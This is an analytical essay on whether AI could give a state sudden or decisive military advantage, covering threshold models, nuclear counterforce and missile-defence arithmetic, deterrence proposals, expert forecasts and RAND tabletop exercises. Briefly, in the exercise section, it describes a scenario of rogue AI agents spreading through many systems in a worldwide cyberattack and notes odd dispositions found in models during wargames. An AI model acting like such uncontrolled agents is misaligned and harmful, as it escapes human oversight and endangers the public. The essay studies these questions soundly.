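Air defense is a simpler example. Suppose a warship can shoot down 40 missiles in one attack. An enemy that goes from firing 10 missiles at a time to 40 has quadrupled its capability, but an analyst who counts hits on the ship will record no progress. If the enemy then fires 50, 10 get through. Counting the interceptors left after each attack would have revealed the enemy's progress earlier.

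The ship's owner can raise the threshold by adding interceptors, which illustrates the skeptics' point that war is a contest. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that there is no discrete threshold of superintelligence that automatically gives supremacy to a state that reaches it a week early. The outcome depends on the gap between rivals. If both sides improve at the same pace, neither may ever cross the other's threshold, however capable their systems become. The case for a sudden military effect therefore requires either a large lead or a target that the enemy can't improve quickly, such as a railway's old signaling software. The case is hardest to make for an attack on nuclear forces, because destroying nearly all of the weapons may still count as failure.

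### Waiting for the last human step

In 1986, a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though most of its other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In his model, making a product takes many steps, and its value depends on the quality of all the steps multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the whole product.

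Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to machines. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains how it works. A worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. If machines of quality θ take over *k* of the tasks, the worker can spend more time on each of the others, and output becomes

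θᵏ × (*ah* / (*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a staff officer does five tasks by hand, each at a quality of 1, and output is the product of the five qualities, which is 1. If a machine with a quality of 0.8 takes over three of the tasks, the officer has two and a half times as long for each of the other two. If quality rises in proportion to time, output rises to 0.8³ × 2.5², or 3.2. If the machine took over all five tasks, output would fall to 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

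In this model, partial automation can gain a lot, so the strong version of the last-step claim, that it gains little, is false. Partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory of prediction and judgment would suggest. But Gans and Goldfarb also find that organizations may have to automate tasks in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly. A reader of Imas's essay inferred that professionals in such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

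The last-step claim is much stronger when speed matters more than quality. Suppose an air defense crew goes through ten steps for each incoming drone, at a minute per step, or 600 seconds in all. If machines take over nine of the steps and do each in one second, the total falls to 69 seconds. Automating the final approval too cuts it to ten seconds, which makes the crew almost seven times faster, nearly as large a gain as the first nine changes together. If thirty drones arrive within ten minutes, one officer who spends a minute on each can approve shots at only ten of them, however fast the other steps are.

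*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI can improve for a long time with little effect on work and then transform it. In the paper's model, a person has to check whatever AI produces. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the final result, but the chain is more likely to fail than a single step. Longer chains become worthwhile only once AI is reliable enough, and improvements before that point may change little. In a simplified example, a job has ten steps that each take 15 minutes by hand. A check takes 10 minutes and catches every failure, a failed chain restarts from its first step, and the AI's own time isn't counted.

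| AI's success rate per step | Fastest arrangement | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everything by hand | 150 minutes |
| 50% | Everything by hand | 150 minutes |
| 60% | Five chains of two steps | 139 minutes |
| 80% | Two chains of five steps | 61 minutes |
| 90% | One chain of ten steps | 29 minutes |
| 99% | One chain of ten steps | 11 minutes |

An evaluator who measured only the time saved would see no change while the AI's success rate rose from 10 to 50 percent, and might conclude that AI was useless for this work. The next 40 points would cut the human time by four-fifths. Demirer and colleagues found some support for the model in records of civilian work, where the steps AI performs tend to be consecutive. Nobody has tested it on a military staff, where failures can be much harder to detect and a failed strike can't be restarted.

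Armies may also deliberately keep a human approval step. The officer who approves a strike is there to take responsibility and to catch mistakes such as the one at Minab, so the step would remain even with a better model unless a government decided to remove it. Results from systems with human approval may greatly understate how fast the same systems would be without it, and they are of little use for estimating how many more schools those systems would hit.

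Dependence on every link also creates a danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large economic gains must wait until most weak links are automated, but that weak links may speed up the harm because damage to a single link can be very costly. An attacker needs to break only one link in an enemy's supply system, while an army automating its own supply needs nearly all the links to work. AI may therefore become dangerous as a tool for sabotage before it transforms how armies run campaigns.

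### Jumps in the history of technology

These mechanisms show that sudden change is possible, but not how common it is. To find out, the research group AI Impacts (2015) began a survey of past technologies, which it updated until 2021. The researchers extended the past trend in a measure such as the height of the tallest building, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new invention represented. If bridges had been getting a meter longer each year and a new one was 100 meters longer than the last, it would count as a discontinuity of about 100 years.

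Across 38 measures, the project found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Twelve of the measures (32 percent) had at least one jump that large and robust. Some events count under more than one measure. For example, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in a converted bomber, was a jump in the speed of both passengers and military payloads (Grace 2020).

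| Technology | Measure | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Converted bomber, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| Breech-loading rifles | Rate of fire | No apparent jump |
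| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | None above 10 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | None above 10 |

AI Impacts mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so it describes the 32 percent as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, and the figure can't be read as the chance that AI will jump. Many of the trends also run for decades or centuries, so the chance in any one year is far lower. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, did not register as a large jump even in its own field.

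Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the trend it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster. Lindsay's complaint about extrapolation therefore applies to claims of sudden change as much as to forecasts of smooth growth.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest military case of sudden change, but even here, whether the change was sudden depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though it considers that evidence weak. Explosive energy per weight, however, rose enough that a single aircraft, and later a single missile, could destroy a city. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the bomb on Hiroshima, but it took nearly 300 bombers instead of one.

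A military analyst in 1944 who studied only the results of bombing would have had no reason to expect Hiroshima. That evidence was accurate but almost irrelevant to predicting the atomic bomb. The useful evidence was in laboratories, where physicists had discovered fission in 1938 and a team in Chicago had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

### How much modest effects prove

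Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the battlefield evidence about AI. Let W be the hypothesis that war itself limits what AI can achieve, T the hypothesis that a threshold lies ahead, and E the evidence that effects have been modest so far. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the two hypotheses is true. Then

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | T) × P(T)]

Suppose the probability of seeing modest effects today is 0.9 if war limits AI (W) and 0.8 if a threshold lies ahead (T), since nobody has reached it yet. Starting from even odds, the probability of W after seeing modest effects is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, which leaves 47 percent for T. The evidence from recent wars would therefore move a neutral observer by about three percentage points.

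More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help much. Ten independent wars with modest effects would raise W to only 76 percent, and wars fought with the same software are not independent. The starting probability matters more. Someone who gave a threshold a 20 percent chance before seeing E would still give it 18 percent afterward. These numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion holds whenever the evidence is about equally likely under both hypotheses.

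Better evidence would come from tests where the two hypotheses predict different results. Evaluators can record how far agents get in failed attempts, since a model that completes 28 steps of a 32-step attack is much closer to success than one that completes three, though both score zero. An army can also remove a suspected bottleneck in an exercise. For example, it could let agents run one force without human approvals, against people or weaker agents, and give the opponents several weeks to adapt between rounds. Any advantage the agents gain should mostly disappear as the opponents adapt if war itself is the limit, but much of it should survive if the need for human approval was the limit.

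Suppose an exercise has a 60 percent chance of finding a lasting advantage if there is a threshold and a 20 percent chance if there isn't. Finding such an advantage would raise T, the probability of a threshold, from 47 to 73 percent, and not finding one would lower it to 31 percent. An exercise can't reproduce a real war, but it could still be far more informative than another campaign in which AI sorts targets for officers to approve.

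Such tests are possible only if believers in a threshold say in advance where it might be. Suppose there are ten levels of capability, and the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of them. If AI passes five levels without a large effect, the probability of the threshold hypothesis falls from 50 to 33 percent, assuming that W predicted no large effect at any level. A believer who moves the threshold up after every disappointment avoids this drop, but then no result could count in the theory's favor either. Naive extrapolation has the same defect when its defenders call every modest result a confirmation and can't name a result that would change their minds.

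## Strategic arguments about decisive advantage

Some believers in a threshold place it at superintelligence. They expect the first state to reach it to be able to disarm every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, and they think a lead of a few years or even months could be enough. No war has tested anything like this, so both sides must argue from how weapons, enemies and governments have behaved before.

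### From a small lead to a disarmed enemy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of the claim in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines a country that reaches superintelligence and gains the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers. They compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and automated factories turn their designs into millions of interceptors and billions of drones. The country could then destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack and shoot down any missiles that survive. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and he finds it plausible that "mere months" would be enough if AI improves itself fast enough.

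Compressing progress into less time makes a small lead look large. If a century of progress takes ten years, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead equals about six years.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was the fourth-largest in the world, well dug in, and at least as large as the American-led coalition's force, but he estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

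The Gulf War comparison does not fully support Aschenbrenner's claim of decisive advantage. The coalition already had its guided bombs and stealth aircraft in service, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A country two years ahead in research might have excellent designs but few finished weapons. As Dumbacher (2025) points out in *The Path of Most Resistance*, AGI is information technology, and it has no military effect until somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's other example is an Iranian attack on Israel in which, he writes, defenders intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. At that rate, three missiles would still get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads, they could destroy three cities.

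He suggests several ways to counter nuclear weapons. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He gives no cost or schedule for any of them.

Jim Mitre of RAND made a more cautious version of the claim to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) says that AGI "might" produce a decisive "wonder weapon", and gives the example of a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. This is a much smaller claim than Aschenbrenner's, because the enemy would still have its missile submarines. Mitre also testified that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

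Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advances in AI could rupture the balance of power. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The proposal makes sense only if such a bid might succeed.

### Which limits would bind any intelligence

Weisiger gives the most direct reply. Unlike Lindsay, who considers AGI close to impossible, he grants that someone builds it and asks what would still prevent a decisive advantage. His argument relies on six premises, some more durable than others.

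He first argues that the weaker mind in a contest can protect itself against a genius by being unpredictable. Suppose a general can attack through a northern or a southern valley, and the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time if the enemy has guarded the other valley and 20 percent if it has guarded the same one. A general who decides by flipping a coin wins half the time, however clever the enemy is. James Fearon, a political scientist, makes the same point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

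This premise holds however intelligent the enemy is, but it limits only the enemy's ability to guess. If the enemy's AI also designs better sensors and weapons, and the two chances of success drop to 40 and 10 percent, the general wins only a quarter of the time, even with the coin. Weisiger's example is the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, which could have ended with the Germans encircled if the Allies had understood it sooner. He argues that an AGI could have identified the best gamble, but that it would still have been a gamble. He adds that a military AGI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could exploit. The attacks on the Go program KataGo support this claim, but they are evidence about systems built so far.

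His second premise is that modern firepower destroys massed troops, so armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. He writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." But the strength of a defense depends on the weapons available. No general in 1916 could reason around the trenches of the Western Front either, but by 1940 tanks, aircraft and radios had made fast breakthroughs possible. An AGI might likewise design technology that can break through today's defenses.

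Weisiger also expects enemies to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and nets against drones. Any enemy that survives the first attack will have a reason to look for a counter, whatever it faces, but it may not find one in time. A related premise is that weapons don't last long in a war between equals, so the rate at which factories replace them limits even a perfect commander. Robots that build robots could eventually raise that rate.

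The premise about nuclear retaliation matters most. Weisiger can hardly imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike "in a world in which hiding nukes is easier than finding them" and launching them is easier than stopping them. His conclusion follows if those conditions hold, but Aschenbrenner predicts that AI will reverse them, so Weisiger has assumed the point in dispute.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Even a state that grew a hundred times richer through AGI couldn't safely march into a nuclear-armed rival's capital as long as the rival could still retaliate.

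Weisiger's last premise is that victory doesn't secure political aims. The United States had more than enough military power in Iraq and Afghanistan and still could not impose its preferred form of government. He doubts that even a perfect propagandist could get people to act against their core interests, and he expects suspicion of AI propaganda to harden resistance. Such resistance would limit any conqueror that needs local cooperation, but it would matter much less to a state that only wanted to destroy a rival's data centers or seize an island. Aschenbrenner expects robot police to let a dictator rule without loyal soldiers, and they might also reduce an occupying army's need for cooperation.

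### How a disarming strike might work

The best reply on the nuclear question is Pimpale's long essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which has a shorter version in AI Frontiers, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). A counterforce strike targets the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Pimpale's scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038 and doesn't require superintelligence. In it, AI has automated most programming and routine office work and greatly speeds up engineering. Either the United States or China has gained a large lead and needs another two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm its rival.

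A disarming first strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime. Missile silos, bomber bases, submarines in port and mobile launchers in their garrisons are at known locations, so the attacker would only have to find the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

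Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, discussed most of the same technologies in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The first three columns of the table below follow Pimpale, and the last lists countermeasures from that interview and from Fearon.

| The attacker's task | Where the technology stands | What AI would have to add | What the defender could do |
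|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the order to retaliate | Stealthy, fast-arriving weapons already exist | Cyberattacks on warning and command networks | Keep backup command posts and give submarines standing orders |
| Find submarines at sea | Very hard over long distances | Better detection and tracking | Use quieter boats, decoys and protected waters |
| Find mobile launchers | Easy in peacetime, hard once they disperse | Large, cheap satellite networks and automatic image analysis | Build tunnels, hang netting, add decoys, drive faster |
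| Limit civilian deaths | Accuracy is improving | Guidance precise enough for very small warheads | Bury weapons more deeply |
| Shoot down surviving missiles | 44 American interceptors, each about 55 percent accurate | Thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space | Add warheads, decoys and other means of delivery |

**Delaying retaliation** needs the least help from AI, in Pimpale's view. In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled an American strike on Russia with 799 aimpoints and 2,890 warheads. Their plan put extra submarines in position by keeping some at sea past their return dates while others left on schedule, so Russia would notice only a few late arrivals. But delay alone isn't enough. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. Russia's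 Perimeter system, as Pimpale describes it, can pass launch authority to a bunker if nobody can reach the leadership.

Submarines at sea are harder to find. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes, but the defender could play recordings of submarines from underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

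The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of eight, and the attempts were independent, it would sink all eight only 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). At 99 percent per submarine, it would succeed 92 percent of the time. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, since AI is good at searching images and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. The search area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A launcher that drives 50 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 7,900 square kilometers after an hour, but within only 55 after five minutes, so more frequent satellite passes would help the attacker greatly. But if the attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive and can't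 change course, the launcher could be anywhere within about 220 square kilometers on impact, even if the attacker knew its exact position at launch. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples that area. Having to stay on roads would confine the launcher to part of the area, but tunnels would hide it from satellites.

More precise weapons would change the politics of an attack more than its chance of success. Pimpale estimates that very small warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, conventional weapons may also come to threaten mobile launchers, so the attacker might not have to use nuclear weapons first. A president who would never order a nuclear attack that killed millions might consider an attack with these weapons.

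### The shield and the secret

Pimpale writes that the plan depends on missile defense because some weapons will survive any first strike. Today's defense would be far too weak. If the United States fired four of its 44 interceptors at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 11. It would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one (1 − 0.45⁴) and about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11.

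The proposed replacement would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $100 billion at $1 million apiece, or $1 trillion at $10 million apiece. If each lasted five years, the owner would have to launch 20,000 new ones a year. Pimpale thinks AI could cut unit costs by orders of magnitude and bring the system within a superpower's normal defense budget. This is the weakest cost assumption, because AI mainly saves engineers' time, and a rocket also needs metal, fuel and a factory. By comparison, Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

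The first strike and the shield must together be extremely effective to stop every warhead. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, by the Pentagon's estimate. If a strike destroyed 99 percent of them and the shield stopped 90 percent of the rest, each warhead would have a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one did would be about 45 percent (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰). If the strike were 99.9 percent effective and the shield 99 percent, that chance would fall to 0.6 percent. Both figures assume independent failures, and overlooking a single submarine would invalidate them because all its warheads would survive the strike.

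Even a perfect missile shield might not protect an attacker from nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. He concedes that an AGI might detect the smugglers, but he doesn't see how the attacker could be confident of catching all of them.

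Strategists disagree about how effective a strike on an enemy's arsenal must be to be worth launching. One school holds that losing even a few cities in retaliation would make the attack senseless, so a strike that destroys 90 percent of the arsenal is no better than none. The other school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A state that takes the second view would need less help from AI before it was willing to risk an attack or threaten one.

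A more serious problem is that the plan depends on surprise, and no state could hide 100,000 interceptors. Winter-Levy observes that a state could improve its analysis of existing intelligence without anyone noticing, but its rivals would see it fill the ocean with sensors or build a huge missile defense. A rival that saw the missile defense being built could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers years before the system was ready, and the attacker would lose the chance of an easy peacetime strike. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as something harmless, such as space data centers. The disguise might hide the satellites' purpose, but a mysterious fleet of that size could still alarm a rival enough to make it disperse.

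Pimpale replies that the side with better AI can answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can invent the next. That is plausible for software, but less so for tunnels, netting and additional warheads, which require no AI. China added about 400 warheads between 2020 and 2025. At that rate it would add 160 to 400 more in the two to five years Pimpale allows for the attacker to prepare.

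Pimpale's assumptions about software, however, already look cautious. The essay expects AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, and frontier models now often finish day-long software tasks. The research could therefore be ready well before the mid-2030s, and the delay would come from building and launching.

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all stress that no one can rehearse a disarming strike, but an attacker could rehearse part of one by following enemy submarines for years and checking its tracks against the boats' departures and returns. It couldn't test whether thousands of weapons would work at the same moment against an enemy trying to respond, and a simulation is only as good as what the attacker knows about that enemy. Even 100 perfect rehearsals wouldn't rule out a 3 percent failure rate, which would produce such a run about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈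 0.05).

### How large a lead, and against whom

The argument also depends on the lead lasting. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, doubts that it would. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon because enriched uranium is so hard to get. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial products, and AI researchers publish their main ideas. Dotterrer writes that open-weight models trail the best models by just three months. He concludes that the advantage will go to whoever puts the ideas to use fastest.

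His figures also show why shared ideas wouldn't erase a lead. He reports that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a three-month delay leaves a follower's algorithms less efficient by a factor of only about 1.3 (3^0.25). But America's largest AI infrastructure companies outspend their Chinese counterparts five to one. If spending translated directly into computing power, that advantage would equal almost a year and a half of algorithmic progress. China could narrow the gap, since it has more than twice America's generating capacity and is adding capacity much faster.

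Secrecy could lengthen the lag too. The three-month estimate applies to models that companies have released, and the best laboratories have stronger ones that they keep to themselves. Pimpale expects information to leak less once governments treat AI as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner was more worried about theft, and wrote in 2024 that China could trivially infiltrate American laboratories and might steal a finished model. If that is still true, theft could quickly erase the decisive advantage he describes.

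Danzig told ChinaTalk that AI gives the first mover in cyber operations an advantage that is "significant but perishable". For military power in general, Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into usable weapons with how fast the threatened state adapts. A very rapid improvement in AI could create a period in which the defender has not yet adapted. The table gives a rough assessment of what each step in the argument would need, which is not taken from any of these writers.

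| Step | Size of lead | How long it must last | Opponents it could work against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an enemy's networks | Perhaps months | Until the enemy repairs them | Almost any state, temporarily |
| Win a conventional war | A year or more | Through production of the new weapons and the war itself | States without nuclear weapons, or nuclear states over minor territory |
| Find and destroy nuclear forces | Several years | Two to five years without an effective response | A state with few submarines at sea and its launchers in garrison |
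| Stop the surviving missiles | Several years, plus far greater industrial output | Until the shield is complete, and as long as the threat continues | A state with a small arsenal and no other means of delivery |
| Control other states | Unclear | Indefinitely | States that would rather submit than resist |

Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. That might be enough for the first row. It could be enough for more if AI sped up research tenfold, but the leader would pull ahead much more slowly in manufacturing than in research.

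Even in conventional war, it is uncertain whether AGI would give one advanced army a decisive advantage over another. Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground covered by better sensors and weapons. He makes an exception for a state that could silently disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own.

The choice of opponent changes the nuclear rows most. North Korea has few weapons and China keeps its launchers in garrison, while the United States has several submarines at sea at any time. An attack on the United States might also bring in Britain and France, which also have missile submarines. If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of disarming each of the three, it would have a 73 percent chance of disarming them all.

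### Acting on the belief

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than whether those beliefs are correct. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may start a war by attacking the rival's laboratories, data centers or researchers while it still can, even if that expectation is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how little belief this takes. Let *p* be the probability a government gives to its rival's lead becoming decisive, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* the loss from being dominated and *C* the cost of the attack and whatever follows. Attacking looks worthwhile if

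*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

If domination would be 20 times as bad as the attack and its consequences, and the attack were certain to work, a government would need to put the chance of domination at only 5 percent to justify attacking. If the attack had a one in ten chance of working, the required probability would rise to 50 percent. It would fall back to 5 percent if the attack and its consequences were also only a tenth as bad, as they might be with deniable sabotage.

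Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, conclude that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient, which lowers *q* in the calculation above. They also want the United States to develop counters to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, which should lower *p* for any lead the adversary gains. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

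MAIM instead relies on the threat of attack to discourage a bid for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. It adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. This last objection assumes much of the military power that Weisiger and Fearon doubt superintelligence would have.

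Fear of a disarming strike can also make nuclear forces more dangerous, even if no attack comes. States may let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or plan to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Both measures increase the risk from false alarms. Pimpale recounts that in 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He learned from a second call that it was a false alarm, about a minute before he planned to wake the president.

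Lawfare argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins. This doesn't show that winning would be worthless in the second case, because a state might still prefer to hold the advantage itself. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has a similar gap. It would reduce the danger from a mistaken belief in decisive advantage, but if the belief were correct, the strategy would work only if the United States could find counters as fast as its rival produced new weapons.

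## Forecasts and tabletop exercises

Nobody can yet observe whether a lead in AGI would be decisive, but researchers can study what informed people believe about it and how those beliefs affect their choices. In a forecast, people say what they expect to happen and when. In a tabletop exercise, they play a government's leaders responding to an invented crisis. Neither method measures anything about AGI itself. A forecast can be checked once its date arrives, but an exercise makes no prediction to check and can only show which beliefs lead people to which decisions.

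### Playing the National Security Council

RAND reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. In the American versions, the players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players recommend to the president how to respond. Rich Girven of RAND says the aim is to get structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative.

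*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI. The players had to judge whether the Chinese schedule and the company's claim were credible before deciding what to do.

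Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. How players defined AGI also affected their advice, because it determined how much time they thought was left.

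Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found a similar split over facts in four runs of an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread to so many systems. But the scenario's designers had decided how far the agents would spread, so the players' view is weak evidence of how hard a real outbreak would be to stop.

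The same problem affects the whole series. RAND writes each scenario to be both an acute crisis and an early sign of a future that AI transforms. No player had to respond to the kind of scenario a skeptic would want, in which China spends its $200 billion and gets a somewhat better logistics program. So the exercises can't show that AGI would matter in war. The disagreements among players are better evidence, because everyone in a game received the same reports, so the differences in their advice must have come mostly from what they already believed.

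These exercises also have few players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 players in total, or about 12 per game. But the participants are often people who might handle a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing. Wargame experiments have found odd dispositions in models, and any in this agent would have become part of the China the members practiced against.

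### When AGI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting geopolitical events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects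 it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

People often quote the year 2050 without mentioning that the estimate is conditional. Multiplying each of the experts' conditional figures by 80 percent gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. By this rough calculation, the typical expert's estimate doesn't pass 50 percent until the late 2050s.

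However, an AI could transform war well before it met this definition. An army would pay more than five times an engineer's salary for a system that designed better missiles, even if the system was mediocre at unrelated work such as counseling. A model that a laboratory or government kept to itself also wouldn't meet the definition, because nobody could buy it.

The panelists were also predicting a vote among themselves, and an expected share of votes can be mistaken for a probability. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20 percent even though she sees no chance of rapid progress. The institute had to revise its report on an earlier survey after readers pointed out a mistake of this kind, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability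 that a majority will agree, but the resulting date is when they would agree, which might be later than when the system arrives.

Other groups expect AGI much sooner. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that is mostly junior AI professionals. Sentinel, a forecasting team, has estimated a date for superintelligence.

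| Who answered | What they were dating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' practitioners | "AGI-like" systems | 63% expect them by 2032 |
| Epoch AI's forecasters | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Half expect them by 2030 |
| Sentinel's forecasters | AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task, barring a slowdown or catastrophe | Median 2039 |

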